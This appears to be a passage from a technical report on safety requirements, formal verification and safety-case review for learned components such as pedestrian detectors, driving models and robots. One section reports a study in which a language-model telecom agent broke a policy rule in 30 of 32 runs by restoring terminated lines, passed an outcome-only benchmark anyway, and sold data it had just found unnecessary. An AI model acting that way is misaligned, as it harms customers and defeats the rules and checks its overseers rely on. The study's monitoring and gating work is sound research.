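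Models with equal test scores can also behave very differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) compares sets of models that were identical except for details such as the random numbers used to start the training. Within each set, the models scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data but differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated images or retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The training procedure could not select the models that did well on the stress tests, because they scored no better on the measure it used.

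For example, two pedestrian detectors are tested on 10,000 people, 100 of whom are carrying umbrellas, and each detector misses 100 people. The first detector's misses are scattered, while the second misses everyone with an umbrella and nobody else. On a wet day when half the people outside carry umbrellas, the first still misses about 1% and the second misses 50%. In the notation above, let $S$ be the requirement that the detector finds 99% of people in the test, and let $G$ be that it finds at least 95% on any ordinary day. Both detectors meet $S$ but only the first meets $G$, so $S$ is not sufficient, and it would still not be sufficient if the test had more images in the same proportions.

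More recent work tries to measure performance situation by situation. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises the common practice of giving a component a single failure probability for all conditions, which works very badly for components whose performance depends strongly on context. It proposes a separate, situation-aware estimate for each safety-relevant component, using field data. This would expose the umbrella problem if the features that define a situation include carrying an umbrella, or at least rain.

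Engineers also have to choose what to measure before they know enough to choose well. Burton and Herd explain that engineers may be unable to measure directly whether a model fulfils its safety guarantees, so they measure properties such as precision or robustness and assume that these are related to the guarantees. They should choose these properties based on how the model is likely to fail, which may become clear only later. An argument that the requirements are sufficient is therefore more provisional than the braking calculation, where new information about the brakes could change the numbers but would not usually reveal a kind of failure that nobody had considered.

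### Requirements that no model meets together

The main difficulty with learned components is that their requirements can be consistent even though no available model can meet them all. This would have been true of SMIRK's requirements if they had limited misses to 1%.

Suppose a detector scores every region of an image and reports a pedestrian if the score is above a threshold. The scores of empty regions follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of pedestrians follow one centred on 5, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. One requirement permits 1% misses and another permits 0.1% false detections. The highest threshold that meets the first is about 2.67, which gives 0.38% false detections. Raising it to 3.10 meets the second but misses 2.9% of pedestrians, so no threshold meets both. Both could just be met if better training moved the centre of the pedestrians' curve to 5.42, but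 we can't tell from the requirements whether such training is possible.

Accuracy in good conditions can similarly conflict with robustness, the ability to cope with disturbances in the input. Suppose a detector can rely on either of two cues. A person's outline gives the right answer in 95% of images, with or without noise from the camera's sensor. The texture of clothing gives the right answer in 99% of clear images but only 50% of noisy ones. If the requirements are 98% on clear images and 90% on noisy ones, neither cue meets both. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a model can end up "extremely conservative" and perform poorly as a result. It recommends research on combining robustness with real-time adaptation, for example by switching between models.

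Switching would solve the problem in this example, but it would add another requirement. To reach 90% on noisy images, the system would have to recognise at least 89% of them as noisy, and the developers would also need evidence that it does.

Sometimes a team can prove that no model can meet its requirements. In Banks and Ashmore's example, a very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce sensor readings like those of flight, because the laser altimeter picks up stray reflections and the accelerometers register almost nothing. Suppose 100 recordings have identical readings, 70 from flight and 30 from landings. Any fixed model gives all 100 the same answer, so it is wrong about at least 30. More data of the same kind cannot separate the flights from the landings. Banks and Ashmore suggest that the designers may have to add another sensor. Most perception tasks have no such proof, so a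 team whose tenth model fails a requirement cannot tell whether to train an eleventh or change the requirements.

Requirements can conflict before anyone trains a model. Burton points out that one model may have to serve several safety goals, each with its own acceptance criteria, and he treats the result as an optimisation problem. Burton and Herd add that stakeholders may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An optimiser can find the best compromise only after someone has decided how many ghost brakings to accept in order to avoid missing one pedestrian. The sources of the requirements may also conflict. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements from regulations, incident reports and expert knowledge, which would then be checked using formal methods, data and human review. The paper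 lists as an open question how to detect and resolve conflicts between those sources.

### Specifying less, or promising less

Some researchers accept that a complete specification is out of reach and ask how much can be done without one. Salay and Czarnecki (2019), in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*, propose writing down what can be said about a concept and using it at various stages of development. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, in their survey, illustrate this with kinematic wireframes of pedestrians, which are jointed stick figures that move as bodies do. Developers could use these figures to look for gaps in the training data or to reject detections that no human body could produce.

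A partial specification can expose some errors, but meeting it does not make a detector good enough. A shop-window dummy, for example, may fit the wireframe perfectly. If a wireframe of a walking adult excludes someone in a wheelchair, the partial specification is incorrect and could make the detector worse. Shahbeigi and Hawkins think the approach is viable but say that a sufficient partial specification is hard to define. They expect developers to need monitoring during operation to cover what the specification leaves out.

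Another approach avoids defining the concept and asks what the rest of the system needs from the component. Burton and Herd write the resulting safety contract as

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)),$$

where $I$ is the set of inputs, $M$ is the model, $A$ stands for the assumptions and $G$ here stands for the guarantees on the model's output. Whenever an input satisfies the assumptions, the output must satisfy the guarantees. Since no realistic model always does, they judge it by the probability that it fulfils the contract, weighted by how often each input occurs.

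*Safe AI* (2022) sketches a way to calculate the guarantees from the controller, the part of the system that acts on what the component reports. The method starts with the set of safe states and works backwards to the weakest condition on the component's output that lets the controller keep the system in that set. The car in the braking example needs 50 m to stop. If its controller brakes fully once the reported distance to an obstacle falls to 60 m, the car stops in time as long as the reported distance is never more than 10 m too long. This requirement follows from the car's design, without any reference to pixels.

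Perception contracts develop the same idea. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception contract assigns a set of outputs to each true state of the system, and the component conforms if its outputs fall within that set over a stated part of the environment. In the braking example, the set for an obstacle 50 m away would contain every reported distance up to 60 m. According to *CUBICS*, evidence that the perception component fulfils its contract can also support the assumptions of the components that depend on it.

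Deriving requirements this way does much to make them sufficient, because the calculation starts from the goal, but other difficulties remain. A component that reported an obstacle 40 m ahead on an empty road would never exceed the 10 m limit, so the engineers need another guarantee against ghost braking, and the two may be hard to meet together. To test conformance, they also need images for which they know the true distance to every obstacle, so somebody must first decide what counts as an obstacle. *Safe AI* describes its method as initial ideas that still need stress-testing on challenging real systems.

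The simplest response is to restrict the ODD so that the component has fewer conditions to handle. Burton expects that for many applications, developers won't be able to make a convincing argument without limiting the scenarios in which the system operates or how often it must be available. Banks and Ashmore would restrict their aircraft to conditions covered by the data until the developers can collect more. The restrictions may have to be as severe as SMIRK's, which limit it to an empty road in clear daylight.

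Restricting the ODD makes all three attributes easier to establish, but only if the system stays inside it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that developers lack a standard way to describe an ODD, are unsure how much detail to include, and now need functions that detect when the vehicle enters or leaves it. Suppose an ODD excludes fog, fog is present for 2% of driving time, and a monitor fails to notice 5% of it. The car then spends 0.1% of its time, or about nine hours in a year of continuous driving, in conditions that the safety argument does not cover. The monitor may itself be a learned component that needs its own correct definition of fog. An ODD also does not exclude conditions that its developers did not know were relevant. For example, "clear daylight" includes both a high sun and one just above the horizon, shining straight into the camera.

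### When one model does the whole task

Each of these replies assumes a separate component whose output engineers can specify. An end-to-end driving model maps camera images directly to steering, acceleration and braking. The requirement to report every obstacle by 50 m may not apply to such a model, because it need not report obstacles. Engineers can require the whole car to stop in time, but they lose the step where they could have tested perception separately from braking.

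Some of these models also accept spoken or written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) considers vision-language-action (VLA) models, which combine images with language and produce both driving actions and explanations in words. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The paper extends conventional hazard analysis to cover instructions and offers two reusable argument patterns in GSN, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by situation, such as intersections, lane changes and overtaking.

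Like precision and recall, the two patterns are needed together, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first perfectly. But they don't establish correctness, because someone still has to decide which instructions are dangerous in which circumstances. "Turn left" can be safe when the passenger says it and dangerous two seconds later. Yu and colleagues applied their method to one system, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator. One of the functions they used to derive its safety goals is processing camera information "properly", which is no easier to test than "identify pedestrians". They added the goal of accepting safe instructions partly so that the car would not collect too many penalty points on its way to the destination, which is a reasonable aim in a simulator but not obviously a safety requirement for a road.

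Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by exchanging messages and calling software tools, raise the problem in another form. They are supposed to follow written rules. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 recorded runs in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, handled simulated calls to a telecom company. It checked the runs against 20 rules, which were extracted from the company's policy and troubleshooting instructions and then audited by people. Because the agent had no separate components, the requirements applied to the recorded sequence of messages and actions.

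One rule prohibits the agent from restoring a phone line after it has seen a record that the contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome, not the agent's steps. If a team had used the benchmark score as its derived requirement, that requirement would have been far from sufficient.

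Another rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data. It applied in 181 runs, and the agent never broke it. In one of those runs, the agent checked twice, found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, told the customer that there was plenty left, and sold an extra gigabyte for $2. The rule was presumably meant to prevent such a sale, so the agent complied with it while defeating its purpose, much as SMIRK passed a braking test by beginning to brake. Huang also checked whether each sale followed a reading that showed the allowance was exhausted, and this flagged five runs.

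Software outside the model can enforce some rules. Huang replayed the recorded runs through a gate that inspects each proposed action, and it rejected all 30 prohibited restorations. If every relevant action goes through the gate and the gate keeps an accurate history, that rule is guaranteed to hold whatever the model does. But the replay did not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. A gate also cannot make an agent do something, such as run a diagnostic after a repair. This gate also relies on the recorded contract status, which may be out of date.

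Huang found 49 runs that were not flagged by the benchmark score, the rules, the check on the agent's reasons or a statistical monitor. He does not count these runs as compliant, because they could contain failures that none of the methods was designed to detect. For example, an agent might break no rule and state only true facts, but have been given facts selected to mislead it. No requirement in the set covered that case, and no method could check for it until somebody wrote one.

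General-purpose models make it harder to know which requirements to write. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers discover what such models can do after training them, so a hazard analysis done beforehand may omit a capability that nobody expected. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against, so assessors argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This avoids the need to specify correct behaviour, but it depends on a sound comparison, and Lee and colleagues point out that many of the existing systems were never formally certified. If an organisation's system runs on another company's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving the organisation with evidence about a model it no longer uses.

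## Checking requirements by proof and formal analysis

An engineer can work through a few braking calculations by hand, but a real car has many more components, and engineers may not think to try the dangerous combination of circumstances. If they write their assumptions, requirements and goal as formulae, a program called a solver can search every combination the formulae allow. The solver either finds a combination in which the goal fails or proves that none exists, although it may run out of time on a large problem.

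### Contracts and counterexamples

Engineers usually set up the search by giving each component a contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee. Suppose the car in the braking example has two contracts.

- Camera: if the view is clear, it reports every obstacle by the time the car is 50 m away.
- Brakes: if the discs are cooler than 400 °C, the car slows by at least 5 m/s² from 0.5 s after a report.

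Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the two assumptions, $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the two guarantees, and $G$ for the goal that the car stops in time. $D$ contains the remaining assumptions: the view is clear, the obstacle stands still and the car travels at no more than 20 m/s. The engineers ask the solver for values that make this formula true:

$$D \land (A_1 \Rightarrow G_1) \land (A_2 \Rightarrow G_2) \land \lnot G.$$

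In words, every component keeps its contract and the car hits the obstacle anyway. The solver might return the following counterexample.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Speed | 20 m/s |
| Distance at which the camera reports the obstacle | 50 m |
| Temperature of the brake discs | 420 °C |
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s |
| Deceleration | 3 m/s² |

This car needs about 77 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s (about 46 km/h). The discs are hotter than 400 °C, perhaps after a long descent, so the brakes' guarantee does not apply. Testing the camera and the brakes separately would not reveal the fault, because both meet their contracts.

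The engineers could add a requirement that the driving software keep the discs below 400 °C and rerun the search. If the solver proves that no counterexample is left, the requirements are sufficient for every combination of values, including those that no tester would have tried, provided that $D$ holds.

When two components' contracts rely on each other, both contracts can be satisfied while neither component does anything useful. Suppose the camera's contract assumes smooth braking, because jerks blur the image, and the brakes' contract assumes steady reports from the camera. If the braking is jerky and the reports are erratic, both assumptions are false, so neither contract is violated. Rushby discusses similar circularity in safety arguments and suggests interpreting each sub-claim assuming the earlier sub-claims are true, so that no two can support each other.

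Contracts also let engineers replace a component without repeating the whole proof. A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. If a new camera reports obstacles at 60 m but only in daylight, its contract does not refine the original, which also applied at night.

A stopping distance covers a single manoeuvre. For behaviour over time, engineers can prove that a system never leaves a set of safe states. *Safe AI* states the goal of emergency braking as $EB(S) \subseteq S$, where $S$ is a set of known safe states and $EB(S)$ contains the states that braking can lead to from $S$. If the engineers wrongly include an unsafe state in $S$, a proof that the car stays within $S$ does not show that it stays safe.

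### Requirements that no controller can meet

Suppose a car must brake hard when it detects a pedestrian, and must not brake hard when another vehicle is following within 10 m. A solver that checks only for a contradiction will find none, because the car can meet both requirements whenever the road behind it is clear. But if the car detects a pedestrian while another vehicle is 8 m behind, no controller can meet both.

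Let $e$ stand for what the environment does, $r$ for the car's response, and $R(e, r)$ for the statement that the response meets all the requirements. The set of requirements is consistent if $\exists e\, \exists r.\, R(e, r)$, so one harmless situation in which the car can meet them all is enough. The set is realisable only if a controller can produce a suitable $r$ for every $e$ that the assumptions permit. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* defines the check in these terms.

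The controller must also choose its response without knowing the future. Suppose a car had to sound its horn two seconds before a pedestrian stepped into the road. The right moments could be marked on a recording afterwards, but a controller could not meet the requirement, because it cannot always predict two seconds ahead that a pedestrian will step out.

Engineers can make the braking requirements realisable by deciding which one takes priority, or by allowing the car to brake hard for a pedestrian whatever is behind it. They can also add an assumption that a pedestrian and a close-following vehicle never appear together. The solver will then report that the requirements are realisable, but the assumption is false on any busy street, so the conflict remains and the solver can no longer find it.

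A component can also meet a requirement vacuously, because the situation the requirement covers never arises. For example, a detector that never reports anything satisfies "when the component detects a pedestrian, the car brakes hard". To catch this, engineers can use the solver to search for a case in which the system meets all the requirements and the component detects a pedestrian at least once. If no such case exists, the system can meet all the requirements only if the component never detects a pedestrian.

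The developers of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) saw the effect while experimenting with the requirements for a concept aircraft that can hover. They removed the requirement that the aircraft start in hover mode, and changed another to require a speed above 30 knots in that mode. They expected the tool to report a conflict, but it found the set realisable because the aircraft could avoid hover mode. When they restored the starting requirement, the tool found the conflict.

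### What FRET finds

FRET accepts requirements written in a restricted form of English. Each requirement names a component and a response, and may also give a mode of operation, a condition, a probability or a time limit. The tool translates the requirements into temporal logic, which can express terms such as "always", "before" and "within 30 seconds", and passes them to a solver. NASA says that detecting conflicts with the tool helps ensure that requirements are complete and correct. As this report uses the terms, however, a search for conflicts directly tests only consistency and realisability.

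Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used the tool on requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They started with 146 requirements in ordinary English, which earlier researchers had derived from a hazard analysis. Some combined several duties and others repeated each other, so the team split and merged them into 117. The work took two researchers ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot.

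The solver found that one requirement conflicted with two others. The first required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. The other two required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming, one when the spoken command was incomplete and the other when there was too much background noise. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot has to confirm it immediately and also wait. Each requirement looks sensible when read alone, as in the example of the pedestrian and the following vehicle.

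The team proposed changing the first requirement so that the robot uses several means of communication before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but did not report the outcome. A robot that never confirms such commands now satisfies the requirement, because the new wording restricts when the robot may confirm but does not require it to. This may be harmless, since other requirements from the same hazard cover validation before the robot carries out a command, but a reviewer would need to check.

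In four of the six categories of requirements, the solver also reported problems at the first moment of operation, apparently because nobody had fully specified the robot's starting state. The safety requirements were the largest category. The solver crashed on one group of them and timed out on two others, so nobody yet knows whether the robot can meet those three groups of requirements.

FRET cannot check whether the numbers in a requirement are right, and Chakraborty and colleagues stress that a valid formal requirement is not necessarily correct. The expert helped the team replace "in a timely manner" with 30 seconds in a requirement about corrective action, and "a high level of accuracy" with a probability of at least 0.9 in one about detecting collisions. The expert drew on experience of laboratory experiments for both figures. A robot that misses one potential collision in ten would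 meet the second requirement. If misses were independent, it would detect all of 20 potential collisions only about 12% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how hard the robot can push and what else would stop it.

FRET's realisability check also ignores probabilities, which appear in ten of the 117 requirements. It treats "detects collisions with probability at least 0.9" as "always detects collisions". This can produce false alarms, because two requirements that conflict when the robot must always meet both may be compatible when it can sometimes miss one. A positive result is also less useful for a learned component, because it applies to a perfect detector, which nobody can build.

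Translation can also remove important content. One original requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another was that it stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only what happens after the robot detects speech, so a robot that never listened would satisfy it vacuously.

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four earlier cases, each with between 20 and 121 formal requirements. For an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements and 20 test cases. The researchers discussed these with the partner, studied the tests and added 28 more detailed requirements, so two-thirds of the final set were not written as requirements at the start. For an inspection rover, they formalised 28 requirements from a hazard analysis and verified them against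 models of the rover. Such a proof applies to the real rover only if the models match it. For a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages, the researchers also generated software monitors from the requirements, which detected violations while the system was running.

These cases show that formalisation can expose conflicts and omissions in requirement sets of realistic size, but it doesn't close the semantic gap for perception. In the dressing robot's requirements, "potential collision between robot and user" is a single true-or-false variable. The solver can check what follows when the variable is true, but not which sensor readings should make it true.

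### What a proof about a neural network establishes

Neural-network verification starts from those readings. Engineers choose a set of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the network has the property for every input in the set. A common choice is robustness around one image $x_0$:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad f(x) = f(x_0).$$

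This means that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the network $f$ gives the same answer.

A network with two input pixels shows how such a proof works. Suppose it computes the score $2\max(0, x_1 - x_2) - 0.3$ and reports a pedestrian if the score is positive. For an image with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the score is 0.5. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The network therefore reports a pedestrian for every image in the region, and the proof covers infinitely many images without testing any of them. If each pixel may change by up to 0.2, both can equal 0.4. That image is a counterexample, because its score is −0.3. In a large network, the calculated limits usually become looser from layer to layer, so a verifier that relies on them may fail to prove a property that is true.

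A successful proof is little evidence of safety unless it covers the right region and the right property. When a pedestrian takes one step sideways, many pixels change by far more than 0.1, so the proof does not apply to the new image. Robustness also does not mean that the original answer was right. If the network misses the pedestrian in $x_0$, the proof shows that it misses the pedestrian in every image in the region. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image, including images of an empty road, also satisfies the robustness property.

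To prove the camera's contract in the braking example, engineers would need a formula describing every image the camera could produce of an obstacle 50 m away. They lack one for the same reason they use a learned component. They can describe some physical changes mathematically, such as the haze in the stop-sign derivation discussed later, but they must still judge which changes matter on the road.

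*Safe AI* separates the safety of a system in an open environment from the question of whether a trained model stays within certain bounds for a given set of inputs. The two are linked because engineers have to align the model's tolerances with the other components. For example, the controller described earlier, which brakes at a reported distance of 60 m, can tolerate an overestimate of up to 10 m. Even a flawless proof that the error never exceeds 12 m would not be enough for that controller.

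### Causal models of the car and its surroundings

A solver checks only the assumptions that engineers give it, so they also need a way to find the ones they left out. A structural causal model of the system and its environment could help. It uses an equation to calculate each variable from its direct causes and random variation. In a model of the braking example, rain would affect both the camera's range and the tyres' grip, and both would affect whether the car stops in time.

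*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) uses structural causal models as the basis for a formal world model that combines causal links with logical constraints and probabilities. The model describes, in machine-checkable form, the conditions under which a system can operate safely. It is meant to support analysing hazards, deriving requirements and monitoring the system during operation.

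In the braking example, engineers could check completeness by following every causal path that leads to a collision and asking whether a requirement or assumption covers it. If the model links worn tyres to weaker braking but neither $D$ nor $S$ covers tyres, the check exposes a gap. To check consistency, they could compare the limits for the same variable in different parts of the project. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that perception models, simulators, monitors and safety cases may each contain a different interpretation of the operating limits or of acceptable risk. If the same rain is classified as light in the simulator and heavy in the monitor, a test in one does not support a claim about the other.

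Common causes can also change the numbers in an argument. Suppose it is raining in 10% of encounters with obstacles. In rain, the camera reports late in 5% of encounters and the road is too slippery in 20%, and neither happens in dry weather. Overall, the camera is late in 0.5% of encounters and the road is too slippery in 2%. If the two problems are independent of each other in rain, they occur together in 0.1% of all encounters. This is ten times the 0.01% that an engineer would calculate by treating them as independent overall. A design that can cope with either problem but not both may therefore need stricter requirements.

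Zou also distinguishes predicting what will happen from working out what would happen if conditions changed. For example, accident records might show fewer collisions in fog because drivers slow down. A model that learned only this correlation could lead to the conclusion that fog is safe, and so support a requirement that lets a car keep its normal speed in fog. A causal model would include the drivers' speed and show that the lower risk depends on it.

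These checks depend on a graph that people have to draw. If nobody includes a low sun as a cause of late detection, no path through the graph will reveal it. Ladkin and Sieker compare hazard analysis and writing requirements to proving a negative, since both require people to show that they have thought of every possibility. People also have little experience with these checks. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples from automated driving, which show how to apply it but not how many faults it would find in a full set of requirements. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the potential of causal modelling in requirements engineering as not yet fully explored.

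### Should the whole argument be formal?

Contracts and temporal formulae cover the requirements, but a safety argument also contains claims about evidence, people and procedures. Rushby thinks logic should be the benchmark for judging the whole argument, mainly because it separates reasoning from subject matter. Reviewers who accept the premises must accept any conclusion that follows by the rules, so they can concentrate on whether the premises are true. He regrets the influence of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher whose model of argument many safety engineers use, because Toulmin gave up this separation. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises.

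Most safety arguments fall short of proof, so Rushby wants to adapt classical logic to them rather than abandon it. He also criticises Goal Structuring Notation and the similar Claims-Argument-Evidence notation because parts of their meaning are undefined or depend on the software tool. This matters most when several teams share an argument, because one team may establish a claim under assumptions that are false where another team uses it. Rushby found no tool that checked for this.

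Patrick Graydon of NASA has objected that advocates of formalised safety arguments offer little evidence for the benefits they claim. Writing an argument as formulae takes time and specialist skill, and it may exclude reviewers who know the system well but cannot read the notation. If most of the dangerous mistakes are in the premises, this extra work may go into the part of the argument where it helps least.

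SMIRK's faults suggest that both are partly right. If the team had written its requirements as formulae, a solver could have found the stretch between 80 m and 94 m that the derived requirements left out, and shown that a car can begin to brake and still hit the pedestrian. But it could not have determined whether 93% was the right figure.

A partial approach is to formalise only the links that a program can check easily. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, in *Checkable Safety Cases*, connect claims in a safety case to the hazards, requirements and design models they refer to. If an engineer adds a hazard, their tool warns that the argument has no claim about it. If someone changes a requirement, the tool can flag the old verification results as out of date. Other checks cover whether each refinement is correct and whether the argument still holds when the ODD changes. One safety goal in their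 example, a car that drives itself through junctions, is to give passengers "a safe and comfortable driving experience". The tool can confirm that other requirements trace to this goal, but people have to decide what it means and whether it belongs among the safety goals.

The dressing-robot study supports formal methods better than a bare assertion would, because it lists the conflicts that the solver found. It does not fully answer Graydon, even for requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues did not systematically record how many points they had to clarify or how the answers changed their formulae, and no second team reviewed the 146 original requirements without the tool. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from carefully questioning an expert for ten hours, which a team could do without writing any formulae.

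## Checking requirements by structured review

Reviewers can also question a safety argument systematically without turning it into formulae. They need a method partly because safety cases can be very long. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges*, by Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025). Reviewers who first have to find the argument in such a document may comment mainly on its presentation.

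### Working through an argument

The best-known method has four stages. Tim Kelly, who helped develop safety arguments at York, published it in 2007, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group later adopted it in the GSN standard.

To understand the argument, the reviewer first finds each claim, the reasoning and evidence offered for it, and the context in which it applies. For SMIRK, this means tracing the 93% accuracy requirement up to the four-second requirement and down to the test score of 94.4%. The reviewer then checks the argument's form, looking for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. The third step is to check whether the argument and its supporting documents are complete and clear enough to judge. "Identify pedestrians" would fail this check until the team specified which people it meant and at what distances.

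In the last stage, the reviewer decides whether the premises are convincing enough to support the conclusion, and looks for reasons to reject it. The standard lists six attributes to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. A reviewer who considered coverage could compare SMIRK's 80 m with the 94 m implied by the allocated requirement and find the gap. One who considered relevance might notice that a test in which the car only has to begin braking is weak evidence that it will avoid a collision.

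Each stage of the review is harder than the one before, and the last requires the most knowledge of the system. A reviewer who runs out of time will therefore have checked the form of the argument but not whether its requirements are sufficient. The last stage is especially hard for the certification authority's reviewers, who usually know less about the system than the developers who review the case first.

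*Criteria to Systematically Evaluate (Safety) Assurance Cases* (Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues, 2019) proposes a broader set of criteria and separates those about structure from those about content. *Assurance Case Templates* (Chowdhury, 2021) lists five criteria for structure: syntax, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency. The seven criteria for content are a convincing basis, rigour of the argument, quality of the hazard analysis, completeness, repeated arguments, confidence, and whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

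The quality of the hazard analysis affects correctness most directly, because requirements derived from the wrong hazards will be wrong too. Rigour and completeness affect sufficiency. None of the twelve criteria is named after consistency, which is hard to check by reading. The dressing robot's 117 requirements, for example, form 6,786 pairs. A reviewer who spent a minute on each pair would need 113 hours and could still miss a conflict among three requirements. Solvers are much better suited to checking consistency.

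Chowdhury demonstrates the criteria in a simple case study and gives a preliminary evaluation of a real safety case for an airport surveillance system. The evaluation of another real safety case, for reducing the vertical separation between aircraft, covers only syntax and traceability, so it does not test the criteria that matter most for correctness and sufficiency.

### Giving reasons for confidence

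A safety argument diagram soon becomes unreadable if it includes every reason for trusting every step. *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2011 proposal to divide the material in two. The safety argument contains only what bears directly on safety, and a separate confidence argument explains why readers should trust it. Assurance claim points connect the two. Each one marks a point on the diagram and refers the reader to a confidence argument about that point alone.

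The author can attach a claim point to a piece of context, an inference or an item of evidence. For SMIRK, a claim point on the context might justify considering only upright pedestrians, and one on the evidence might explain why the test images are representative. The most important claim point would be on the inference from the allocated requirement to the 93% threshold. Its confidence argument would have to show that a component meeting the derived requirements recognises pedestrians reliably enough for the car to stop.

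Part of that argument is a calculation of how early the component must recognise a pedestrian. A car at 70 km/h that brakes immediately at 8 m/s² needs about 24 m to stop, and a pedestrian running towards it at 15 km/h covers another 10 m in that time. The component must therefore recognise the pedestrian before they are 34 m apart. If they start 80 m apart, they reach that distance in about two seconds. At ten images a second, the component has about 20 images in which to recognise the pedestrian. A miss rate of 7% may therefore be harmless if the misses are scattered, but the confidence argument would have to include evidence that they are.

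Borg and colleagues' feasibility analysis can show that 93% is achievable for a detector, but not that it is enough. Their system tests are more relevant, but with two collisions they don't support the threshold well. A written confidence argument would not have produced a better threshold, but it would have made the weak support easier to see.

### Looking for reasons to disagree

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why the argument for it might fail. Safety engineers usually distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence or arguments against the claim itself, from undercutting defeaters, which weaken the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, SMIRK's two collisions rebut the claim that the car always avoids pedestrians. SMIRK's accuracy score also depends on the number of empty test images, which undercuts the inference from a high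 score to safe behaviour.

GSN has an extension for drawing defeaters on the diagram and marking the parts of the argument they defeat. Suppose a reviewer objects that a low sun could blind the camera. The team could respond by testing in low sun, excluding low sun from the operational design domain, or explaining why the risk is acceptable. If the objection remains on the diagram, later engineers can see why the requirement exists and what would reopen the question.

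Reviewers have to look for defeaters deliberately because of confirmation bias. Ayoub and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case missed the design flaws that led to the loss of one of the fleet. The people who wrote and reviewed the safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely before. Ayoub and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge separately how far each item supports its claim and how far it fails to. They add that looking only for failings would create the opposite bias.

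Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, requires the makers of a system to be sure that they have attended to all defeaters, meaning doubts and objections. This is a sensible aim, but a team can't check its list against doubts that nobody has thought of. The classification in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) can at least remind reviewers of problems that arose elsewhere.

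### Calculating confidence

After a review, somebody still has to decide whether the argument as a whole is strong enough. Rushby (2017) gives a reason to express that strength as a number. DO-178C has 62 objectives for software at Level C but only 26 at the less critical Level D. If the argument for a less critical system may be weaker, it would help to know how much weaker. Ayoub and colleagues add that people are bad at combining many uncertain judgements, so they would have reviewers judge only the individual items of evidence and let a program combine their judgements.

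Many proposals use Bayesian networks. An analyst draws a network that resembles the argument, assigns probabilities to the items at the bottom and specifies how each higher claim depends on those beneath it. In one example by Denney, Pai and Habli, confidence that a computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. If the weights are equal, and the proof is certainly right but the specification is certainly wrong, confidence in the computation is in the middle of the scale, even though the software has been proved to do the wrong thing.

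Other proposals use Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates evidence against a claim from lack of evidence. Ayoub and colleagues ask a reviewer to divide a total of 1 among three judgements about each item: that it is sufficient ($s$), that it is insufficient ($i$), and that the reviewer can't tell ($u$). When two independent items support the same claim, the combined value for "sufficient" is

$$s = \frac{s_1 s_2 + s_1 u_2 + u_1 s_2}{1 - (s_1 i_2 + i_1 s_2)}.$$

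The denominator corrects for conflict between the two items. If each has $s = 0.5$, $i = 0.2$ and $u = 0.3$, the combined value is about 0.69. Ten such items would give 0.99. That might be reasonable if they were independent, but ten tests on the same mislabelled images would also give 0.99, even though the labelling error would affect all of them.

Ayoub and colleagues use a weighted average when different items of evidence cover different parts of a claim. In their example, the claim is that a system meets ten safety requirements, with formal verification covering three and testing covering the other seven. If the testing is entirely convincing and the verification is worthless, the method gives a sufficiency of 0.7 for the claim that the system meets all ten, even though there is no good evidence for three of them.

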